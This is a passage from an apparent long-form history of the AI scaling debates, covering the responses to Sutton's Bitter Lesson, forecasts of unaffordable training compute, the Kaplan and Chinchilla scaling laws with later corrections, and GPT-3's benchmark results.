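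These examples show that the pattern has recurred, though Sutton picked fields in which general methods had already won. Chess and Go are also unusually favorable to such methods, because a program can generate unlimited practice games. The lesson is weaker than the strong scaling hypothesis. Sutton gave no rate of improvement and did not claim that any existing design was good enough, so someone who thought general intelligence still needed several new learning algorithms could agree with the whole essay.

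### What the critics got right

Six days later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that Sutton was wrong. Brooks had just attended a workshop on deep learning at the National Academy of Sciences, and reported that designing a network's structure for its task was much more fashionable there than Sutton's view.

Brooks argued that AI research still relied on human ingenuity, but in different places. Image-labeling networks work well because people designed them to recognize an object wherever it appears in the picture. They lack other features of human vision, such as a stable sense of color, and one network for driverless cars mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign. Brooks wrote that fixing these problems with more labeled pictures would still build in human knowledge, through the labels.

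GPT-2 partly supports this. Its knowledge came from people, and the GPT-2 paper thanked the "many millions" who had written, shared and upvoted the text. But those people were not working for OpenAI, which benefited from their effort without paying for labels. Brooks also wrote that most problems need a network designed for them, whereas GPT-2 attempted translation, summarization and question answering with a single general design. That single design also weakens an objection from the data scientist Katherine Bailey in *The Wrong Classroom* (2019). According to KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020), Bailey held that the purpose of AI research is to understand intelligence, and that training a new model from scratch for every narrow task misses this purpose.

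In 2019 an independent developer trained a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 that matched the original in most technical details, but reported in *Addendum* that the copy performed significantly worse. Evidently, performance depended on skill in training as well as parameter count.

Max Welling, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, replied that Sutton had overlooked the importance of data. Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI and had helped write the GPT-2 announcement, quoted the reply in a newsletter, *Import AI 143* (2019). Welling argued from the bias-variance tradeoff. A model with few built-in assumptions can fit almost anything, so with little data it will fit accidents of the sample. Assumptions supplied by people prevent this, but they introduce some error if they are wrong. A model needs this human knowledge only when it lacks enough data. Welling gave the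 example of self-driving cars, which he said need some built-in understanding of the physical world.

This limits Sutton's lesson without refuting it, and later evidence from science supports Welling. Michael Nielsen, a writer and physicist, quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer as saying that some particle physics calculations are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but work once researchers build in the symmetries of the problem. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and credited the same combination of deep learning and built-in symmetries for progress in protein folding.

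GPT-2 complicated the idea of scarce data, however. It set records on Penn Treebank and another collection, each with only 1 to 2 million words of training text, but fell far short of the record on the One Billion Word collection, the largest of the eight. Radford and colleagues attributed that result partly to the collection's size and partly to its shuffled sentences. On the small collections, knowledge from millions of unrelated web pages made up for the missing data, without anyone adding assumptions about the task. This helps only where related data is plentiful. GPT-2 had only 10 megabytes of French to learn from, and it remained far behind systems designed for translation.

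Brooks had a strong case about the efficiency of learning. People often need only a handful of examples where a network needs millions. Scale has not closed this gap. *Headroom for AI development*, written after GPT-4, puts the difference between a person and a small language model trained on 10 trillion tokens at about four orders of magnitude. But a company can tolerate inefficient learning if text is plentiful and computation is cheap enough.

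Brooks doubted that the growth in computation Sutton relied on would continue. Training already cost more than individuals or large university departments could afford, and some computer architects reported that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was lengthening from one year to twenty. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. Sutton's argument depends on the price of each operation, which can keep falling even if single chips improve slowly. But GPT-2 was more than ten times the size of a model from the year before, and cheaper computation could not explain so large a jump. OpenAI had mostly used more computation, which a laboratory can keep doing only while someone is willing to fund it.

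## The argument that scaling would become unaffordable, 2018 to 2020

In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), published the year before GPT-2, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated how fast the computation used to train well-known AI systems had grown since 2012. They measured it in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 10^15 operations per second for a day, or about 10^20 operations. AlexNet, an image recognition network from 2012, took about 0.006 petaflop/s-days to train. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, took about 1,860, some 300,000 times as many.

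The compute used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months (3.5 in the first published version). That is about an elevenfold increase each year, which OpenAI rounded to tenfold. Moore's Law, the two-year doubling long typical of computer chips, would have given only a sevenfold increase over the whole period. Better chips therefore explained only part of the growth, which came mostly from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

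OpenAI believed that the hardware used for the largest training runs cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy. It expected cost to limit the trend eventually. But the world was spending about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware, and OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term.

### Extending the line to a trillion dollars

Two months later, Ryan Carey calculated in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) how long anyone could keep paying for larger experiments. The compute used in the largest experiment was growing tenfold a year, while the price of an operation fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment would therefore rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including preliminary runs.

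Carey assumed that a private company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, roughly a year's research and development budget at Amazon or Google. The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, a share it had spent on the Manhattan Project. Companies would reach their limit in about 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in 5 to 6. If new hardware made computation a thousand times cheaper, the trend could last another 3 to 4 years.

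Some people who followed these forecasts took the line further. A trillion dollars is 100,000 times $10 million, or five tenfold steps, so on Carey's figures a single run would cost that much between early 2024 and mid-2025. Their argument went roughly like this:

1. The cost of the largest runs is rising almost tenfold a year.
2. By about 2025, one run will cost $1 trillion.
3. Nobody can pay that, so the growth must stop before then.
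4. Progress depends on the growth, so unless general intelligence arrives first, progress will stall and disappointed funders will withdraw, as they did in the earlier slumps known as AI winters.

Tenfold growth could not continue indefinitely, but that alone did not imply an AI winter, because growth can slow without stopping and better methods can partly compensate. Carey's figures also gave a reason to expect substantial progress before the money ran out. Within 3.5 years, the trend in compute would pass 7 million petaflop/s-days, the median estimate of what it would take to simulate a human brain for 18 years.

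In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Ben Garfinkel argued that OpenAI's data should, by default, make people more pessimistic. If the field had been using far more compute than people realized, each unit of compute had contributed less to progress than they thought. Researchers in other fields, such as drug development, usually treat fast-rising spending as a bad sign for future progress, and Garfinkel wanted a clear reason to treat AI differently. His point was fair for average returns up to 2018, but it did not settle how much progress the next tenfold increase in compute would bring, particularly in language. The largest language system whose compute OpenAI worked out, a machine translator, had used about 79 petaflop/s-days, far less than AlphaGo Zero.

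### Pesenti and the wall

At a conference in July 2019, Jérôme Pesenti, Facebook's vice president of AI, said that companies like Facebook and Google were already reaching the most compute they could afford for one experiment, a problem that was "keeping me up at night" (VentureBeat, 2019). He still saw gains from using more compute and expected the companies to continue doing so, but he called growth of tenfold a year "just not possible".

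In December, Pesenti made the argument more firmly to Will Knight of Wired (Knight 2019). When Knight asked whether OpenAI's doubling time was a worry, Pesenti replied that the cost of top experiments was rising tenfold each year. An experiment might now cost seven figures, he said, "but it’s not going to go to nine or ten figures", because "nobody can afford that". He said the field would at some point hit a wall, and in many ways already had.

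Pesenti began the answer by saying that deep learning behaves better and solves broader tasks when people scale it up, though Wired's headline focused on the wall. The wall was mainly a limit on budgets, and Pesenti thought researchers in most areas now had to weigh costs against benefits and get more out of the compute they had. Pesenti ruled out nine-figure experiments but not eight-figure ones, which implied a ceiling somewhere between $10 million and $100 million.

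### Energy, access and diminishing returns

Other researchers were asking how much this computation cost and who could still take part. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum ran several language models on one to three GPUs for up to a day and measured the power they drew. They then estimated the energy used in full training from the hardware and training times that developers had reported, added 58% for cooling and other overhead, and converted the total to carbon dioxide emissions at the average rate for US electricity.

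| Training job | Carbon dioxide (pounds) | Cost at cloud prices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large translation transformer | 192 | $289 to $981 |
| BERT, a Google language model, on GPUs | 1,438 | $3,751 to $12,571 |
| GPT-2 | no estimate | $12,902 to $43,008 |
| Automated search for a better transformer, on GPUs | 626,155 | $942,973 to $3,201,722 |

The last figure for carbon dioxide is about five times what an average car emits in its lifetime, fuel included. It is for a search in which a program tries out a great many network designs, and it assumes ordinary GPUs. On Google's specialized chips, the same search would have cost $44,000 to $147,000. VentureBeat applied the car comparison to "systems like OpenAI's GPT-2", but Strubell and colleagues gave no carbon estimate for GPT-2 because Google had not published the power draw of the chips involved. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network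 Training* (2021) later stressed how difficult it is to assess such emissions accurately.

Strubell and colleagues also counted the experiments that come before a finished model. Training one of their own language-analysis models a single time cost $52 to $175 in cloud computing. Developing it took 4,789 training jobs over six months, at an estimated cost of $103,000 to $350,000. They feared that university researchers would be unable to test good ideas, and recommended a government-funded computing center for academics.

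A month later, Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, gave the practice of "buying" better results with massive computation a name, Red AI. They wrote its cost as

cost ∝ E × D × H

where E is the cost of processing one example, D the number of training examples and H the number of experiments with different settings. A team that doubles all three pays eight times as much. Performance, by contrast, grows at best with the logarithm of model size, and they cited Sun and colleagues for similar diminishing returns from data. In a sample of 60 conference papers, between 75% and 90% at each conference aimed mainly at accuracy. Schwartz and colleagues wanted researchers to report the number of operations behind every result and to treat efficiency as an achievement. They granted that the investment still paid off, at a falling rate, and left open whether a point of saturation existed.

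*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) gave the largest estimates of the compute needed to reduce error. In its theoretical analysis, halving the error takes at least four times the data. A flexible network also needs parameters in proportion to its data, so each example takes four times as much compute to process, and total compute rises at least 16-fold (2^4). Thompson and colleagues then examined 1,058 papers and estimated that compute for image classification had actually risen with about the ninth power of performance, so halving the error would take about 500 times the compute. A cruder measure, based on reported hardware and training time, gave roughly the fourteenth power, or about 16,000 times the compute.

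With the steeper figure, cutting the error on the standard ImageNet test from 11.5% to 5% would take 100,000 times the compute and cost about $100 billion. Thompson and colleagues offered this estimate to show how much more efficient the methods would have to become, and did not expect anyone to spend that much.

These projections are fragile. A second curve, which fitted past results about equally well, gave a cost of $10^19 for the same improvement, 100 million times as much. The projections also varied greatly by task. On one question-answering test, the first curve gave a cost of only about $10 million for cutting the error by more than half. The estimates also include a separate training run for each benchmark, whereas a company that trains one general language model can spread the cost over every task the model performs.

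### The growth rate

These arguments combine three claims: the growth rate could not last, nobody could pay the sums required, and the money would be better spent on other things.

The growth in training compute slowed sooner than most skeptics had expected. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, about twice the estimate for AlphaGo Zero two and a half years earlier. On OpenAI's trend, it would have used about 500 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. According to a forum post, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, compute for the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten doublings on the trend.

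Growth then resumed at a lower rate. *Trends in AI*, updated by the research institute Epoch AI in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Over seven years, fivefold annual growth multiplies compute by about 80,000, while tenfold annual growth multiplies it by 10 million.

| System | Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Estimated cost of the run |
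| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | 1,860 | about $3 million |
| GPT-2 (2019) | no estimate | $13,000 to $43,000 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3,640 | about $5 million |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5.8 million | $490 million |

The pause in the overall trend, which tracked only the most expensive run in any field, hid a very large increase in the cost of language models. GPT-3 cost at least 100 times as much as GPT-2, by estimates that use different methods, but about as much as a laboratory had already spent on Go. OpenAI could therefore scale up language models enormously without setting a new record for spending.

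### The absolute sums

Training costs did reach nine figures, contrary to Pesenti's prediction. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, cost $490 million. That is about 100 times the estimate for GPT-3, for roughly 1,600 times the compute. Cost rose less than compute because each operation had become much cheaper.

No public estimate yet puts the cost of a single training run at $1 billion or more. Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's cost data to July 2026, and the most expensive run is still in the hundreds of millions of dollars. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027 at that rate. Epoch's current figure is 3.5-fold a year.

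Companies can evidently afford to spend billions of dollars on computing, however. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, a figure Epoch AI interprets as covering all of Anthropic's research computing. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

What a company can afford depends on what it expects to earn. Carey had based the limit on private spending on the research budgets of 2017, but said it would lift if economic gains from AI were large enough to justify the investment. OpenAI had made its forecast conditional on "sufficient economic incentive". Epoch AI estimates that by 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year. Before then, investors had to cover losses in the belief that returns would come later. Anthropic expected to lose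 $5.2 billion in 2025 on $4.5 billion of revenue. In 2019, when GPT-2 was barely usable, Pesenti had little evidence that such revenue would come.

Epoch AI reports that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. Spending has neared that figure at about the predicted time, but it covers the whole industry's data centers and equipment, which serve users as well as training. The total is some 2,000 times the estimated cost of training Grok 4.

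### Whether the money was better spent otherwise

The claim about better uses is the hardest to check, because nobody tried the alternative. Those who called for efficiency were right that it could bring large gains. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Thompson and colleagues had themselves estimated that three years of better algorithms improved image classification as much as a tenfold increase in compute would have.

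But companies used cheaper computation to train larger models, and they also raised their budgets. Epoch estimates that spending on training grows about 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar about 1.5-fold, which together roughly account for the fivefold annual growth in compute. Thompson and colleagues presented a choice between more efficient methods and stagnation, but efficiency and spending both rose steeply, so it is impossible to tell from the record how much progress either would have produced alone.

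The concerns about energy and access have grown more serious since 2019. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and emitted the equivalent of about 150,000 tons of carbon dioxide, about as much as 10,000 Americans emit in a year. That is more than 500 times the emissions of the architecture search that Strubell and colleagues made famous. The run cost an estimated $490 million, which no ordinary university department could afford. xAI did not publish the kind of price tag that Schwartz and colleagues had asked for, so Epoch had to base its estimates largely on the company's often vague public statements.

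## The OpenAI scaling laws and their reception, 2020

People who thought scaling would become unaffordable could estimate what a larger training run cost, but they had little evidence of how much the extra computation would improve a language model. OpenAI supplied much more in January 2020 with "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", a paper led by Jared Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, and Sam McCandlish of OpenAI. Kaplan and colleagues used their measurements to advise laboratories on how to divide a fixed amount of computation between larger models and more text, but the measurements have held up much better than the advice.

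### What OpenAI measured

Almost all the models were transformers, like GPT-2, and all were trained on an enlarged version of GPT-2's collection of web pages linked from Reddit. The enlarged collection contained 20.3 million documents, or about 23 billion tokens. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the amount of training text ranged from 22 million tokens to nearly the whole collection. A standard run had 250,000 steps. At each step the model processed about 524,000 tokens and then its parameters were adjusted, for a total of about 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes through the full dataset.

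These parameter counts leave out the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. In a small model, the table is far larger than the rest of the model. One two-layer model had about 390,000 parameters by OpenAI's count and another 6.4 million in its table. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the table because models of different depths then followed a single trend line. It later turned out that this exclusion had distorted their advice.

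"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also tested whether a model's shape mattered. A designer can use the same number of parameters to build many narrow layers or a few wide ones. The ratio of width to depth could vary 40-fold with only a slight effect on loss, and a model with six layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model shaped like GPT-2. The type of network still mattered. Older recurrent networks matched transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones, where a model has more context to use.

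### The three laws

Loss followed a power law in each of the three quantities, provided that the other two did not hold it back:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and C the training compute in petaflop/s-days, used as efficiently as possible. L is the loss in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The large constants depend on how the researchers divided text into tokens. The exponents determine how quickly the loss falls as N, D, or C increases.

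| Quantity | Exponent | Fall in loss from doubling it | Fall in loss from ten times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% | 16% | about 9,000 times |
| Data | 0.095 | 6% | 20% | about 1,500 times |
| Compute | 0.050 | 3% | 11% | about 1 million times |

Halving the loss requires 2^(1/0.076) times as many parameters, which is about 2^13.2, or 9,000.

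The 5% fall in loss from doubling the parameters is a larger improvement than it sounds because loss is measured on a logarithmic scale. According to the first law, a model with 1 billion parameters has a loss of about 2.38 nats, so it typically gives the correct next token a probability of 9.3%. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss to 2.25 nats and raises that probability to 10.5%. For a model with 1 million parameters, the probability would be less than 2%.

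The parameter trend held over six orders of magnitude and the compute trend over eight, with no sign of bending at the largest scales. When the researchers tested the models on books and Wikipedia, the loss was somewhat higher but fell in parallel. This was much stronger evidence that loss falls predictably than the four sizes of GPT-2 had provided.

### The advice to build larger models

Training compute grows with both parameters and tokens, so a laboratory with a fixed compute budget must choose between training a larger model on less text and a smaller one on more. Researchers often trained a model until it had almost stopped improving. Kaplan and colleagues found this inefficient, because larger models reached the same loss after fewer tokens. They recommended training a very large model and stopping well before that point.

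"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) estimated that the best model size for a given amount of training compute, C, grows in proportion to C^0.73, and the amount of data in proportion to C^0.27. A laboratory with ten times the compute should therefore use about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the data. With 1,000 times the compute, it would need 6.5 times the data. By these estimates, a shortage of text was unlikely to hold scaling back for long.

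### What the paper left open

Kaplan and colleagues wrote that performance "must flatten out eventually", but they had seen no sign of this, so their formulas don't include a lower limit on loss.

The formulas also contradict each other when extended far enough. If data grows with compute as C^0.27, the data law allows the loss to fall only as C^−0.026, because 0.27 × 0.095 is about 0.026. The compute law predicts a fall about twice as fast, as C^−0.050. At some budget, the predicted loss would be lower than the available data could support, so at least one of the laws must fail by then. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. GPT-3, which OpenAI described four months later, used 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A careful reader in 2020 could therefore expect the loss curve to bend soon, based on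 the paper's own evidence.

The largest gap in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" was that it gave no way to convert a model's loss into a score on translation, arithmetic or reasoning. Its largest model was also only about the size of GPT-2, so any forecast for a model of GPT-3's size extended the parameter trend by a factor of more than 100.

### Related experiments and early reactions

A few months before OpenAI's paper, Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted a similar formula in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019), which varied model size and dataset size together on image and language tasks. Their formula had one power-law term for model size, another for dataset size, and a constant for the error that remains however large both become. They used it to predict the error of larger models from that of smaller ones.

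In October 2020, Tom Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI extended the work beyond text in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. They trained transformers on images, video, image-caption pairs, and mathematics problems, and found that the loss followed a power law plus a constant in each case. This made it harder to dismiss the trend as a quirk of web text. When they fine-tuned their image models to classify photographs, classification kept improving with model size even as the loss on generating images leveled off, which suggests that very small reductions in loss can still matter for a task.

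Henighan and colleagues also returned to the contradiction between the compute and data laws. The blogger nostalgebraist explained their argument in a November 2020 post, and took it to mean that the trend would soon give way to one limited by the amount of data instead of the size of the model. Nostalgebraist accepted the measurements but had a specific, technical doubt about the recipe.

Others drew opposite lessons from the same small exponents. Gwern Branwen saw GPT-3's loss staying on the predicted line as a main reason to take the strong scaling hypothesis seriously. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) later described how scaling had brought remarkable progress even though the laws that inspired it showed very poor returns. According to the essay, most researchers before the 2020s looked to changes in network design for progress. A paper reporting that a transformer's shape barely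 matters and that halving the loss takes a million times the compute could easily have seemed to them an argument for looking elsewhere.

The advice directly shaped GPT-3, according to *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026), a blog's history of the subject. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Other leading models of the next two years followed the same approach, including DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about as much text as GPT-3.

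### DeepMind's correction

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the allocation study on a larger scale in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 44 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best allocation in three ways: by varying the amount of text for each model size, by trying different sizes at each fixed compute budget, and by fitting one formula to all the results. They concluded that parameters and data should grow equally fast. Developers took from this a rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025).

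| | Growth in parameters with 100 times the compute | Growth in data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's advice (2020) | 29 times | 3.5 times |
| DeepMind's advice (2022) | 10 times | 10 times |

DeepMind tested the new rule by training a model called Chinchilla with roughly the compute it had used for Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as many. It outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

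The correction supported both sides of the argument. Skeptics who suspected that laboratories were building huge models for the sake of size were partly right, since the models were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. But Chinchilla succeeded by scaling up the data instead, which is also part of the scaling hypothesis. The correction also made the supply of text a more serious constraint, because 1,000 times the compute would now require about 32 times the data instead of 6.5.

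### Why the two studies disagreed

Much of the difference between OpenAI's and DeepMind's exponents came from OpenAI's exclusion of embedding parameters from its counts. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Pearce and Song took DeepMind's results, counted parameters as OpenAI had, and restricted the analysis to small models. They obtained exponents close to OpenAI's.

Leaving out the table makes model size appear to grow much faster than it does. OpenAI's own 48-layer model has about 3,750 times as many parameters as its two-layer model without the table, but only about 230 times as many with it. The effect fades in large models, where the table is a small part of the total. Lilian Weng, a former OpenAI research executive, reviewed the dispute in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026). According to a Chinese summary, DeepTech深科技's *翁荔最新博文深度拆解Scaling Laws* (2026) ("Lilian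 Weng's latest post takes scaling laws apart"), Weng regards OpenAI's rule as a local approximation that holds for small models.

A second group, Porian and colleagues, reran the comparison in 2024, changing one factor at a time. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* lists three causes they identified. OpenAI had left the network's output layer out of its compute estimates, and it had used the same optimizer settings for models of very different sizes. The third cause was the warmup, the opening phase of training in which the size of each adjustment gradually rises. OpenAI's warmup lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, a large share of a short run, so small models seemed to need more text than they did.

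In July 2026, Diogo Almeida, who had worked on training methods at OpenAI when the paper appeared, gave another explanation in a blog post, *Scaling Laws, Honestly*. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 covered the post in *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧* ("OpenAI's house collapses! Bug found in the original scaling law paper, a trillion in computing power burned for nothing").

Almeida's argument concerns the learning rate, which sets how much a model changes at each step. After the warmup, OpenAI lowered the rate along a cosine curve to zero at the end of the run. Every model got the same schedule and the same limit of about 130 billion tokens. As the rate approached zero, learning slowed and the loss curve flattened. A large model could then seem to have nothing to gain from more text, when in fact the schedule had stopped it from learning. OpenAI reported that final results were "largely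 independent of learning rate schedule". Almeida accepts this for runs with a fixed token limit but not for the unlimited data that the law was supposed to describe. Almeida admits missing the problem at the time because the schedule looked so carefully chosen.

Almeida was right that using one setup for every model size caused problems, but the learning rate's decay to zero was probably not the main reason. Porian and colleagues obtained DeepMind's result even with a constant learning rate, once they had corrected the other factors and tuned the settings for each model size. With a cosine schedule but no such tuning, the exponent for model size was still about 0.57, compared with 0.50 after tuning.

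### Checking the correction

DeepMind's paper also contained a mistake. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed its data and found that its third method, the fitted formula, gave unreliable constants. The fitting program had averaged the errors instead of adding them, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before finding the best fit. DeepMind's researchers acknowledged the mistake. Once corrected, the third method agreed with the other two, which strengthened the 20-to-1 rule.

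Schaeffer and colleagues then found that the parameter counts in DeepMind's paper differed by up to 15.2% from those implied by its descriptions of the models, but the best ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed near 20 whichever count they used. They also altered the counts deliberately to test the result. Multiplying every count by the same number changed the ratio but kept it constant across compute budgets. Adding a fixed amount to every count made the ratio change as compute grew, because the same amount matters much more to a small model. Leaving out the embedding table is roughly this kind of error, which helps explain why it distorted OpenAI's advice so much.

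*(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling, 45 of which fitted power laws, and found that most left out details needed to reproduce them. The general pattern of falling loss is therefore more reliable than any particular exponent, especially for predicting results far beyond the experiments.

### What the error cost

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a rough idea of how much OpenAI's advice cost. It has the same basic form as the one Rosenfeld and colleagues had used in 2019:

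L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. A and B are constants, and the exponents α and β were 0.34 and 0.28 in DeepMind's original fit. Under the 20-to-1 rule, GPT-3's compute would have been enough to train a model with about 51 billion parameters on about 1 trillion tokens. The original fit predicts a loss of about 1.96 nats for that model, compared with 2.00 for a model with GPT-3's actual size and data. OpenAI could have reached 2.00 with about 40% of the compute, or about 60% according to the 2024 refit. These figures are approximate because DeepMind used different text, but they suggest that OpenAI's allocation wasted a substantial part of the compute while raising the loss by only about 2%. That small increase helps explain how GPT-3 could impress people despite the poor allocation.

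The floor also changes the argument about diminishing returns. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, a 2022 forum post, points out that OpenAI's and DeepMind's laws give similar results over a certain range but diverge widely beyond it. Under OpenAI's formula, loss keeps falling toward zero, while under DeepMind's it levels off at E, which the original fit put at about 1.7 nats. If the floor is real, no amount of compute could halve GPT-3's loss. But halving the avoidable part, the loss above the floor, would take only about 50 to 90 times the compute, depending on the fit, rather than the million times OpenAI's exponent implies.

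### Different goals, different ratios

DeepMind's rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter is meant to minimize loss for a given amount of training compute. It doesn't account for the cost of running the model, which adds up when many people use it. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so it can be worth training one on far more text than the rule recommends. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter.

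The opposite holds when text is scarce and compute is plentiful. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) reports that when models train repeatedly on a fixed dataset, with stronger measures against memorization, the best model size keeps growing with compute. For 5 trillion tokens, DeepMind's rule gives 250 billion parameters. The paper's law, extended far beyond its experiments to 10^29 operations, gives about 7,000 times as many, spread over several models. Something like OpenAI's preference for size over data, though wrong for the problem it studied in 2020, may therefore be right for a laboratory that is running out of text.

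### Loss since then

None of these corrections reversed the basic finding that loss falls as models and data grow, and loss was still falling in 2026. OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its base models, which have only been pretrained, on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) took the figures as evidence against the view that pretraining had stopped delivering gains. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

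This is strong evidence against an early plateau, at least on code, but it does not test the scaling laws directly. The figures show loss against release date instead of compute, so they can't separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better data or methods.

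## GPT-3 and the dispute over what its results showed, 2020

The scaling laws published in January 2020 could be used to predict a larger model's loss but not its abilities. At the end of May, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3 that measured both. The loss was close to the prediction, but the task scores ranged from new records to no better than guessing. Readers of the same charts disagreed about whether the method was working or approaching its limits.

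### Eight models on the same text

Brown and colleagues trained eight models of nearly the same design as GPT-2, ranging from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. The largest earlier model of this type, Microsoft's Turing-NLG, had 17 billion. All eight trained on 300 billion tokens, so differences in their scores mostly reflect size. About 60% of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which OpenAI filtered from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes by favoring pages that resembled collections it trusted. The rest came from books, Wikipedia and pages linked on Reddit.

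The researchers tested each model without fine-tuning in zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot settings, using prompts of up to 2,048 tokens. Loss followed the earlier power law across another two orders of magnitude of compute, with only slight deviations.

| Task | GPT-3 zero-shot | GPT-3 few-shot | Best earlier system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last word of a long passage (% right) | 76.2 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
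| Trivia questions (% right) | 64.3 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Factual questions (% right) | 14.6 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 21.2 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| English to Romanian (BLEU) | 14.1 | 21.0 | 38.5 |
| Questions about a document (F1) | 81.5 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tests (average) | | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (% right) | | 49.4 | 76.1 |

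GPT-2 had scored 55 on the questions about a document and 4% on the factual questions, both zero-shot, so GPT-3 was a large improvement. On most of these tasks, it still trailed systems that other researchers had fine-tuned for them, and on the task in the last row it did no better than chance. The French comparison probably favors GPT-3, because the researchers suspected that the 35.0 they had found was not the best score anyone had achieved.

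In April 2020, Yonatan Bisk and colleagues noted that doubling the size of the best model had raised the record on the last-word test by only 1.5%, and wrote that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". A month later, GPT-3 beat that record by 8 points zero-shot and 18 points few-shot. Part of the few-shot gain came from a new format that put a blank at the end of the sentence, which made it clear that the answer was a single word. With that format, even OpenAI's 2.7-billion-parameter model beat Turing-NLG. But the format lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points, so only larger models benefited from it.

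The researchers also devised tasks unlikely to appear in a model's training data. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, 80% of the three-digit ones and about a quarter of the four-digit ones. Only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions appeared in its training text, and its mistakes often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was calculating rather than recalling answers. On analogy questions from an old US college entrance exam, it scored 65%, against 57% for the average applicant. It almost never restored a word spelled backwards. About 80 people per model also judged whether short news articles came from a person or a machine. They were right 76% of the time with the smallest model and 52% with GPT-3, barely better than chance.

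A bug in OpenAI's filtering left some test questions in GPT-3's training data, and retraining the model would have cost too much. The researchers instead rescored GPT-3 on the questions that showed no overlap with its training text. Most scores hardly changed, but the researchers flagged the results of two tests, one of physical common sense and one of ambiguous pronouns.

### What OpenAI conceded

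GPT-3's writing repeated itself, contradicted itself and lost coherence over long passages. Brown and colleagues reported that the model had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge, and did little better than chance on several tests that involve comparing two sentences. They thought its design might be part of the cause, since it reads text in only one direction.

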